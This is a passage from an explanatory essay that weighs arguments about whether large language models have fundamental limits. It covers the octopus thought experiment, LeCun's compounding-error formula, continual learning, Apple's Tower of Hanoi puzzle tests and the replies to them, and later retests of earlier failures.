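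Bender and Koller illustrated this with two people, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and write to each other through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable and studies the messages for as long as it likes, then cuts B off and answers A in B's place. One day A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. Another day A is being chased by an angry bear and asks how to fight it off with a couple of sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail to pass as B, because it has never encountered coconuts or bears and cannot work out what would happen to them.

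They also tested GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019. It gave no coherent advice about the bear and failed at sums such as "three plus five equals". Michael (2020) reports in *To Dissect an Octopus* that they said simple arithmetic was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

That prediction failed almost immediately. GPT-3, which OpenAI described a few weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper, was a much larger model trained in the same way. When Gwern gave it several of their prompts, it got the sums right and, with some coaxing, produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Current LLMs handle all of these prompts easily. The bear prompt was also a poor test, since the usual advice is to fight back against a black bear but play dead for a grizzly, and A doesn't say which it is.

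A model could have memorised "three plus five equals eight", because people write it often. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment that memorising does not explain, in which small transformers learned to add whole numbers from written examples and then got new sums right. Guerzhoy thinks Bender and Koller overlooked inductive bias, a learner's tendency to favour some explanations over others when several fit the data. A learner that favours simple explanations would tend to learn addition, because it is the simplest explanation of thousands of correct sums.

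Guerzhoy compares the octopus to early astronomers, who could not touch the planets or experiment on them. Kepler worked largely from observations that Tycho Brahe had collected. Many theories fitted such records, including some with the Earth at the centre, and a preference for simpler theories helped astronomers choose. An octopus with the same preference might settle on the simplest description of the world that would explain the messages. The comparison is imperfect, because astronomers could see the planets and already knew what a moving object was, but it does make "no way to learn" look too strong.

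Michael defends Bender and Koller on another ground, arguing that the catapult and the bear were illustrations and that the thesis requires only that a system trained on form would fail some sufficiently sensitive test. Bender said the thought experiment was meant to show what the octopus's input lacks, whether or not the octopus could fool A. On this reading, GPT-3's success with the sums does not refute the thesis.

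But the same reading weakens the evidence from GPT-2. Michael points out that GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, and a web page that contains a sum may not contain the right answer. BERT, an earlier language model from Google, completed "A robin is not a ___" with "robin" and "bird" as its top two guesses. This may reflect what people tend to write more than what the model has encoded about robins. If wrong answers are weak evidence that a model lacks understanding, the failures in the appendix did little to support the thesis.

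There is also a danger that no result will ever count as evidence against a claim about what language models can't do. Michael recalls a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense that uses ambiguous pronouns. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of its proposers, what to conclude if a statistical system passed. She replied, "Then the WSC is not the test we thought it was." This turned out to be a good answer, because systems were scoring over 90% by 2020 and other tests showed that they still relied on shallow cues. But Michael adds that no evidence could change the mind of someone who always gave this answer. The claim that some test will expose the octopus has the same weakness, since passing any number of tests cannot refute it.

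Developers have moved away from the pure text predictor that Bender and Koller described. Many now train their models on images as well as text, and add reasoning training. Even if the thesis is true of a pure text predictor, applying it to these newer models would require a further argument.

### A one per cent chance of error at every token

LeCun's best-known argument concerns the way LLMs produce text. They are autoregressive, which means that each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. Let $e$ be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent and nothing can undo them, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

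$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

For an error rate of 1% and an answer of 1,000 tokens, this is $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$, or one chance in about 23,000.

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Cutting the error rate $e$ to a tenth only allows answers to be ten times longer with the same chance of success. A slide quoted in PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* makes this argument "assuming independence of errors" and concludes, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)." In a thread reposted on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun granted that training could make $e$ smaller but said that eliminating the problem would take a model that was no longer autoregressive.

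The formula alone doesn't explain why a model couldn't notice a mistake and correct it. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a reason from a commenter called Razied. An LLM learns from text that people wrote, but when it generates text it has to continue its own. Suppose it is analysing a chess game and writes that the queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books rarely contain that kind of mistake, so the model has few examples of how to recover. It treats the false statement as true, and its next moves make even less sense. Engineers who train robots to copy experts know this problem well, because experts don't demonstrate how to recover from mistakes they never make. Razied thought fixing it would require a dataset of LLM mistakes and human corrections many times the size of the internet.

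GPT-4 did drift when someone repeated the chess test with it. It played legal and decent moves for much longer than GPT-3.5 had, but then lost track of the position and suggested three moves, all illegal.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and identifies three assumptions behind it: that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that they are permanent. None fits LLMs well, and small changes to any of them have large effects.

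The error rate is not constant across tokens, because many tokens are nearly certain once the earlier ones are in place, such as the end of a long word or the closing bracket in a line of code. If a 1,000-token answer contains only 20 risky choices, each with a 1% chance of error, the answer is right about 82% of the time.

The assumption that errors are independent matters just as much. Suppose a model gets 10% of the tokens wrong when answering one question in ten, and none wrong on the other nine. Its average error rate is still 1% per token, yet it gets 90% of its answers right, however long they are. LeCun acknowledged that independence is a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself as it went along (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*).

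Self-correction does the most damage to the formula. Miranda proposes an alternative with two states, on track and off track, and some probability $r$ of getting back on track at each step. Starting on track, the chance of being on track after $n$ steps is

$$\frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n.$$

With $r = 0$ this reduces to LeCun's formula. With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, the probability of being correct levels off at about 91%, even for very long answers. Miranda proposes measuring which curve fits real systems better, especially those with a verifier, a program that checks each step and lets the model try again, but the post contains no such measurements. Chain of thought already provides evidence against the simplest version of the argument. A model can write down a wrong answer and later correct it, so the chance that its current answer is wrong can fall as the text gets longer.

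A defender of LeCun's argument in the *Contra LeCun* discussion replied that a subtler kind of drift remains. As a sample of human writing, a typical LLM passage of $n$ tokens is less probable than a typical passage by a person by a factor of about $\exp(-\tau n)$, where $\tau$ measures how much the two differ per token. For any positive $\tau$, the gap grows exponentially with length. This is correct, but this kind of improbability has little to do with error, since one novelist's book is also very improbable as a sample of another's prose and can still make perfect sense.

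Razied's objection was better than the formula because it identified what was missing: examples of recovering from the model's own mistakes. Reasoning training supplies these without the enormous collection Razied thought necessary, because the model learns from its own attempts, including its mistakes. DeepSeek reported that a version of R1 began revisiting its earlier steps without having been fine-tuned on examples of doing so. These models are still autoregressive, so this was not the redesign LeCun had in mind. Errors can still accumulate over long tasks, but $(1-e)^n$ cannot predict how fast.

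### An object on a moving table

LeCun also has an argument about data that doesn't depend on the formula. In his 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he asked why most teenagers can learn to drive in about 20 hours while a computer with millions of hours of simulated practice cannot. He answered that teenagers already know how the world works, mostly from watching it as babies, so they don't have to drive off a cliff to find out that it is a bad idea. He argued that machines would also need to learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what an action would change.

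He accepted prediction as a way of learning. He called filling in gaps "our best shot at the moment" and said that intelligence might well be "just statistics" of a particular kind. But the method worked for words and not yet for video. A model can give every word in a vocabulary a probability, but nobody knew how to do the same for all the ways a scene might continue.

In that conversation LeCun gave the example of an object on a table. Everyone knows that if you push the table, the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text explained this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, however powerful it became. Within about a year, models trained on text alone were correctly predicting that the object would move. Later models may have been trained on discussions of LeCun's example, but they can also answer variations on it, such as what happens to a cup on a tray when a waiter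 walks away.

LeCun may have been right that nobody had written the fact down, but he was wrong to assume that a model can learn only what a text spells out. People write about waiters, removal vans, and plates that slide off tables when a ship rolls, and a model can combine such descriptions into a rule that none of them states.

This does not refute the broader claim that text provides too little information for human-level intelligence. In the 2024 interview LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about $10^{15}$ bytes through the eyes, some fifty times as much as the text used to train a large LLM. The comparison is hard to interpret because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, and people who are blind from birth learn how tables behave without any visual data, though they have touch. LeCun is now testing whether other kinds of data help. Brown University reports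 that his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models that learn from images, video, audio and scientific data. If they succeed, that will show that such data help, but not that LLMs could not have achieved the same result.

### Models that stop learning

An LLM's parameters normally stay fixed after its release. The model can use what the user tells it within a conversation, which researchers call in-context learning, but this doesn't change its parameters. Continual learning would mean the model kept improving from its own work, as a new employee does over the first few months.

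Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that LLMs don't learn from the results of what they do. In his view, an LLM learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen by acting towards a goal, seeing the result and adjusting. A user may tell an LLM that its advice turned out badly, but the model will be the same the next day. Sutton thinks developers can't solve this by teaching the model everything beforehand, because the world is too big for a training set to include details such as the habits of a particular office or the quirks of a particular machine.

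Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argues more specifically that a model with frozen parameters can't practically imitate a long learning process. Suppose a program learns a game over a million rounds and adjusts its parameters after each. To imitate the program's play in the last round, a frozen model would have to compute the effect of a million adjustments, which amounts to carrying out the whole learning process inside its own layers. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to get the result is to run the learning process itself, with parameters that really change, and that is no longer imitation. He sets aside whether developers could modify the later stages of LLM training to provide real continual learning, but doesn't believe they could.

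One reply is that LLMs stopped being pure imitators when reasoning training began, since that training adjusts their parameters according to results. This addresses part of Sutton's complaint, but not the part about learning on the job, because the adjustments end before release.

Developers also have commercial reasons to freeze their models, so the absence of continual learning is weak evidence that it is impossible. If a model learned separately at each company that used it, the developer would have to maintain a different copy for each, and every copy would have to start again when a better base model came out. Developers who replace their models every few months have little reason to do this. Continual learning also faces technical obstacles. Training a network on new material can damage what it learned before, and an assistant that had to see a task 1,000 times, where a person needs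 ten, would learn too slowly to be useful.

Developers work around the gap by letting models take in very long inputs, keep notes in files and search records of earlier sessions. Whether this is an adequate substitute depends on the job. Notes are fine for a client's preferences, but reading notes on a subject for an afternoon is not equivalent to practising it for a year.

As far as their developers have disclosed, the leading commercial LLMs still had fixed parameters in late 2026, so Sutton and Byrnes have described a real and lasting feature of these systems. It is less clear what this feature prevents. GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős's problem about primitive sets without learning anything permanently, so a model can produce some new knowledge without continual learning. Byrnes's argument applies more directly to cases where a model has to master a large body of ideas unlike anything in its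 training data, and build on them for months. A fair test would give a model with fixed parameters, along with its notes, a field invented after its training ended, and see whether it keeps improving as a person would or levels off. Continued improvement would count heavily against the argument. If the model levelled off, that would support the argument for models with fixed parameters, but would leave open whether developers could let those parameters change after training.

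### From a missing mechanism to a failure

Each of these arguments has two premises: the design lacks some mechanism, and a system without that mechanism will fail at a certain task. If the system then succeeds, either the design has the mechanism after all or the task can be done without it. The success alone isn't enough to tell which. Bender can therefore accept that LLMs add correctly and still deny that they grasp meaning, and LeCun can accept the answer about the table and still think that LLMs lack a proper world model. But they can no longer use the missing mechanism to predict failures of that kind. If they gave up every such prediction, the claim about the mechanism might still matter to philosophers and linguists, but it would give engineers no reason to expect a limit.

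A claim that a technique will never do something can therefore be judged by asking what it predicts before the result is known, and why the people who keep changing the technique won't supply what it lacks. Walid Saba's BLOG@CACM post *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy* shows how a confident "never" can fall short. Saba argues that AI can never replace programmers because an AI must run a program to check it, and the run might never end. A second program that watched the test would have the same problem.

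Saba's prediction is clear and rests on Turing's theorem that no program can always tell whether another will stop. Human programmers can't always tell either, so they stop a test that has run for too long and treat it as a failure. A coding agent can do the same. Saba credits people with an intuition that machines lack, but gives no evidence that this intuition can do what Turing proved no program can. Saba therefore doesn't identify a mechanism that programmers have and software must lack.

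LeCun's compounding-error argument identified a specific ability that autoregressive models would lack, recovering from a mistake, and predicted that the chance of a correct answer would fall exponentially with the answer's length. The argument failed because LeCun gave no good reason why such a model couldn't learn to recover. Byrnes does give a reason why more imitation won't produce continual learning, but offers mainly a belief that other kinds of training won't either, and developers are free to change the design of that training.

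## What failures in controlled tests show

Critics of LLMs can also argue from tasks that the models fail, rather than from what the design lacks. *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, is the best-known attempt. They gave reasoning models increasingly large puzzles and found that the models almost never solved those above a certain size. They wrote that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs". Within days, other researchers noticed that some of the puzzles had no solution.

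### Four puzzles and a collapse

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles because the answers to published mathematics problems may be in a model's training data. They could also add pieces to a puzzle one at a time without changing its rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of $n$ disks to another peg, one disk at a time, with a third peg to help and never a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ |
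| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by slides and jumps, never moving backwards | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ |
| River Crossing | Get $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Roughly proportional to $n$ |
| Blocks World | Rearrange $n$ blocks from two stacks into one, in a given order | Roughly proportional to $n$ |

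The number of moves grows fastest in the Tower of Hanoi. To move $n$ disks, you move the top $n-1$ out of the way, move the largest, then move the smaller disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model that had learned from R1's output, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of effort. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator played through each list of moves. A solution didn't have to be the shortest, but one illegal move made it wrong.

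On small puzzles, versions of Claude and DeepSeek without reasoning did as well as or better than the reasoning versions. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, both kinds of model scored close to zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at about eight disks.

Other results were stranger. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude could make more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. It solved the 31-move version almost every time but failed at an 11-move River Crossing puzzle, typically by the fourth move. Giving the models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made little difference to where they failed.

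A model's failure above some problem size shows nothing by itself, because every finite system fails at some size. A person, for example, could not write out the moves for a 100-disk Tower of Hanoi in a lifetime. The important questions are why the models failed where they did and whether a better model would fail at the same size.

### Impossible crossings and very long answers

The clearest mistake was in River Crossing. The boat held three people in all the larger puzzles, and Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that size. The original tests had counted these unsolvable puzzles as model failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them in a revised version, explaining that a boat for four "fundamentally changes the problem structure". They also replied that most of the models had already failed with three pairs,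 which is solvable, so the mistake did not cause the collapse.

The other objection was that the full solutions would exceed the token limit. Lawsen estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so fifteen disks would need some 328,000 tokens, five times the limit. Thirteen disks would need about 82,000, also over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues removed all cases with more than twelve disks from the revised paper.

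But length limits can't explain the collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. In an earlier version of the paper, Lawsen assumed that models rewrite the whole list after every move, which would have used up the limit at about seven disks. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. In the corrected version, Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop early by choice.

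Near the collapse, the models wrote shorter chains of thought even though they had plenty of tokens left. In the version of the paper that appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of "a fundamental scaling limitation". Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who repeated the test, found that with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task was too long to do by hand, give the correct algorithm, and then put down a wrong list of moves without working it out. This more ordinary cause accounts for the short chains of thought at nine disks and above, but not for the failures at eight disks, where the first illegal move tended to come around move 40 or 50.

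Random slips at a constant rate don't explain Claude's result either. One wrong move spoils an answer, and each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that made a random mistake once in every 500 moves would solve 78% of seven-disk puzzles, 60% of eight-disk puzzles and 13% of ten-disk puzzles. Claude's success rate fell much more sharply, from a little under 80% at seven disks to almost nothing at eight.

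Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that allows a steeper fall. They suppose that attention is slightly inaccurate and that its errors add up as the text gets longer, until they pass a threshold and the model picks a wrong token. The errors are correlated, because the same slightly wrong parameters process many similar tokens. If there are two main directions in which the output can go wrong, their formula for the accuracy on a task of length $c$ reduces to

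$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

where $r$ measures the noise. A model that solves 78% of seven-disk puzzles would then solve about 31% of eight-disk ones. That is still higher than Claude's score, but much closer. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on two Gemini models and DeepSeek-R1, with about 200,000 prompts across eight repetitive tasks. It fitted many of the results well and failed completely on one task.

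If this explanation is right, the model keeps following the same procedure and noise eventually overwhelms it, so "collapse of reasoning" is a poor description. The amount of noise also differs between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did markedly better on these tasks than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The formula can't predict how far future developers will reduce the noise.

### A program in place of a list

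Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Lawsen concluded that the models could reason well when they didn't have to write out every move.

Writing a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is a different ability from carrying out the steps by hand, and Apple's researchers wanted to test the second. Such programs are in many textbooks, so a model could reproduce one from memory. The researchers compared a model with tools to a student who uses software in an exam on integration: the answer may be right, but the teacher doesn't learn whether the student can integrate. That is a fair reason to leave tools out of the test, but it means the result applies only to models without tools.

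Marcus, who defended the paper, has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it. A model that can handle a few disks but not eight looks like an example. Marcus accepts that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, and calls this a weakness in the paper's argument. Marcus replies that people invented computers to do such tedious work reliably, so artificial general intelligence should combine human flexibility with a computer's accuracy.

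That is a reasonable thing to want from a machine, but a system without it may still be able to reason, since people can reason and many of them fail the same test. An LLM that can write and run a program has the combination Marcus asks for, at least on this puzzle. Marcus says that models cannot write such code reliably enough, but Apple's experiment did not test that claim, which is about models with tools.

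Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's two lead authors, gave Marcus a better argument. Even when the researchers supplied the algorithm, so that the models only had to follow it, the models did no better. The difficulty of working out a solution therefore couldn't explain their failure. Chan answered that the models had already learned the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, so supplying it added nothing.

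Shojaee and colleagues point out that the same thing happened with the less familiar Checker Jumping. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle was a backtracking search, which tries moves one after another and goes back when it gets stuck. Anyone following it would still have to search. A cleaner test would provide the actual strategy and ask for one move at a time. *LEAD* (2026) sets up both puzzles this way and also has the model write down the position after each move, so researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a badly recorded one.

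### When other researchers repeated the tests

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, directly tested whether the length of the answers explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, starting each new prompt from where the last one ended, so that no single answer was long. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns instead, they had trouble with as few as four disks. They mostly made legal moves but kept returning to earlier positions.

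This is the best evidence that something other than length was wrong, at least for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But cutting the puzzle into pieces also added work, because each new prompt contained the current position but not the plan that had led to it. The model had to work out again which disk should go where.

The results for River Crossing were very different. On puzzles that had a solution, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat had four seats, and it did worst with five pairs and three seats. The larger puzzle was easier because, with four seats, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this gets 100 pairs across in 197 crossings. No actor is ever separated from their own agent, so the rule about other agents never matters. With three seats, two pairs can't travel together, and the solver has to find one of very few sequences that work.

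The 100-pair result mostly shows the ability to keep up a simple pattern, though Dellibarda Varela and colleagues take it as a sign of strong reasoning. The result does undermine the idea that a puzzle's size measures how much reasoning it needs. Shojaee and colleagues had noticed the same problem when comparing different puzzles, and warned against ranking them by number of moves.

Newer models have since moved the point of failure. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with models from late 2025 and reports that Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through a level at which all the other models tested collapsed.

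### Competence and performance

The dispute over Apple's puzzles depends on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, which is people's knowledge of their language, and performance, which is their actual speech. People who know the grammar of their language still make slips when they are tired or distracted. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone urged researchers to make the same distinction when comparing people with machines. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define the two terms in a way that doesn't depend on whether LLMs "know" anything. Performance is how well a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

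Millière and Rathkopf think researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence unevenly. Researchers ask whether an LLM that does well might have found a trick, but they tend to assume that one that does badly lacks the ability, even though a competent model can fail for several reasons.

A test may demand something besides the ability it is supposed to measure. To test whether a model tracks grammar, researchers can ask it which sentence is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or they can check which one it treats as more probable. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that models often score better with the second method, because a model can be sensitive to grammar without being good at answering questions about it. In another case, people had outperformed LLMs on sentences with nested clauses after receiving instructions and practice that the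 models did not get. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

A model may also fail a test because it has too little computation. One experimental model can run the same layers repeatedly before it answers. It was given a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big, and it had to fill in what was too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Its parameters hadn't changed, so a tester who allowed only a few rounds would have underestimated it.

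Finally, one process inside a network can interfere with another. Researchers trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The networks first memorised the sums they saw and then developed a correct general method, but for a while the memorised answers interfered with it and the networks still got new sums wrong.

LLMs became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) explain that a model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. They compare the failure more to a problem with eyesight than to a problem with thinking. If the model first spells the word out with one letter per token, it has the information it needs to count the letters.

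Explanations like this can be used to excuse any failure, since the cause could always be some obstacle that nobody has found yet. No test could then show that a model lacks an ability. Researchers can avoid this problem by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Spelling out "strawberry" removes the obstacle of tokens, and Lampinen's examples removed the obstacle of missing instructions. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed length as an obstacle in the Tower of Hanoi, but the failure persisted.

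Sometimes people also disagree about what the ability includes. In one kind of analogy test, ABC becomes ABE, and the model has to change MNO in the same way, to MNQ. GPT-3 did well on such puzzles. When Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell rearranged the alphabet, performance dropped, and they concluded that LLMs lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar sequence, which LLMs do badly without tools. Whether the test was fair depends on whether counting is a separate skill or whether a "general" ability includes applying analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet. More data about LLMs won't settle that without an agreed definition of the ability.

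### Right answers from the wrong rule

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models the 480 puzzles in the ConceptARC test. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models usually received the grids as tables of numbers, with one number for each colour. OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% right, compared with 73% for people, who saw the grids as pictures.

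The researchers also asked for the rule in words. In one puzzle the answer was the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right colour, but its rule was to find the rarest numbers, sort them and take the second smallest. That rule worked only because of the arbitrary numbers that stood for the colours. When o3 could also run code, it scored 75.6%, but about 27% of its correct answers came with a wrong rule or one the designers hadn't intended, compared with about 7% of people's correct answers.

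The comparison with people is less certain than those numbers make it seem, because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave with their correct answers. If we count only correct answers given with the intended rule, o3 solved at most 55% of all the puzzles, and people solved between 54% and 68%. So o3's lead disappears, but it is unclear how far ahead people are. The researchers also did not give people the tables of numbers, which might have tempted them into the same shortcuts.

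An unusual rule can still be a good one. Millière and Rathkopf warn against assuming that a model lacks an ability because it does a task differently from people, and say the question should be how widely its method works. Some of the unusual rules here also failed to work on new cases. In a puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the objects by size and colour number and removed the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

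When the puzzles were presented as pictures instead of numbers, the scores understated o3's ability. Even when it could use code, o3 produced the correct grid only 29.2% of the time, but it stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. It often found the rule but failed to draw the result. The same model can therefore look better or worse than it is on the same puzzles, depending on how testers present them.

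### What a null result rules out

Elicitation means getting a model to show the best it can do. Testers can rewrite the prompt, add examples, allow more tokens or more attempts, connect tools, or train the model further on similar tasks. Much of this work now goes into the software around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that writes its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of what it has done. Two teams using the same model with different harnesses can get very different results.

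In the notation used earlier, a model $M$ can do $X$ if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions $B$. Testers only ever try some of the possible conditions. Call these $T$. A null result, in which the model fails every time, supports the statement on the left but not the one on the right:

$$\forall B \in T\;\, \neg R(M, X, B) \qquad \not\Rightarrow \qquad \forall B\;\, \neg R(M, X, B).$$

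Even the statement on the left needs enough trials. If a model fails 25 times out of 25, its true success rate under those conditions could still be as high as 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After ten failures out of ten, it could be as high as 26%. This uncertainty hardly matters for judging whether a model is reliable, but it matters a great deal if one success in twenty would be enough, as it might be for someone looking for a proof or in a safety evaluation of a dangerous ability.

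Apple's researchers tried harder to draw out the models' abilities than some critics acknowledged. They gave the models many attempts and compared them with equal amounts of computation, but the models still did not solve the largest puzzles. When critics blamed the errors on randomness in token selection, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token. It then solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, down from 18.2%, so the randomness had been helping at that size.

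But the tests didn't cover everything, and some very small changes make a difference. Chan noticed that models did much better at the three-pair River Crossing when the prompt used a better-known name for the puzzle, such as "missionaries and cannibals", instead of actors and agents. Someone who had tried only actors and agents would have set the limit too low. Chan also saw models give correct answers that their chains of thought hadn't reached, and suspected that they were remembering a published solution. If so, the familiar name improved the score without revealing any ability to plan, and Chan considered this the best point in favour of Apple's conclusion.

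A model's failure is stronger evidence of a limit when the testers have tried hard to make it succeed, especially if they have trained it on the task. Even then the failure isn't conclusive, as Bai and colleagues' experiment with multiplication showed.

### Three requirements for a good limit claim

Chan thought Apple's paper belonged to a long line of claims about neural networks, going back to *Perceptrons*, in which someone finds a simple task that current systems fail and concludes that their successes are an illusion. Chan proposed three requirements for a convincing claim of a fundamental limit.

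A claim that LLMs have a lasting limit should rest on a strong trend in the data or on theory that applies to real systems, not just on a few toy examples. People are optimistic about LLMs because these models can write fluent English and working code, so a critic should explain why the limit hasn't prevented this and why it will matter later. The critic should also give a reason to expect the limit to persist despite researchers' efforts to remove it.

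*The Illusion of Thinking* does poorly by these standards. It tests models on four puzzles and offers no theory of why they fail. It doesn't explain how a model that can't reason in general manages to write useful software. Its own results suggest that the limit won't last, because reasoning training moved the collapse to larger puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues stress that the training didn't remove the collapse, but no training could do that for a puzzle whose solution doubles in length with every added disk.

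Chan asks critics to explain why a limit will survive, which may be more than any critic can do. They would have to predict what thousands of researchers won't think of, and nobody can do that with confidence without a theorem about all possible versions of the technique. If critics had to meet this standard before saying anything, most true limits would go unreported until long after they mattered. Optimists seldom have to meet a similar standard. Someone who says that LLMs will overcome a failure should also give a reason, and "they overcame the last one" is a fairly weak one.

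The requirements make more sense when applied only to claims as broad as the ones Chan was answering. A researcher who reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without tools, can't reliably write out the moves for eight disks needs only a sound experiment. Similarly, an engineer who finds a crack in a bridge doesn't have to explain why it has carried traffic for years. But if the engineer says that no bridge of this type can ever be safe, people will reasonably ask why others are still standing and whether a different steel would help. Apple's researchers mostly wrote about "current" models and said that these "may" be meeting a barrier. Marcus made a broader claim that has to meet all three requirements, using the results to argue that LLMs are not a direct route to a general intelligence that could transform society.

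Chan is also too hard on toy examples. The four figures in *Perceptrons* were very simple, yet they showed exactly what one kind of network could not do. Bai and colleagues learned more from a two-layer network than they could have from many failures by GPT-4, because they found out why training failed and could then fix it. When a small experiment finds the cause of a failure, critics can predict that the failure should persist in future models that share the cause and disappear in those that don't. Apple's puzzles suited this kind of work because a simulator could check every move, but the researchers recorded where the models went wrong without finding out why.

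## What happened when later systems were tested again

Apple used its puzzles to test particular models on particular dates. Giving later systems the same test shows whether a failure lasted. Researchers and bloggers have done this with several tasks that critics thought LLMs or image generators could not master without some fundamental change.

### A raven with a key in its mouth

In June 2022 OpenAI's new image generator, DALL-E 2, could usually draw the things a user named but often combined them wrongly. When the prompt described an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the lipstick ended up on the astronaut. Researchers use the term "compositionality" for the ability to combine parts in the way the words specify. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of the problem. A commenter named Vitor thought the failures came from the lack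 of an internal world model, and called a real solution "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI.

They bet $100 on it, as Alexander recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. The bet used five prompts, one of which asked for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven perched on her shoulder and holding a key. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three prompts each produced at least one picture that was right in every detail. Gwern would judge any disagreement.

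| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that the bet was won |

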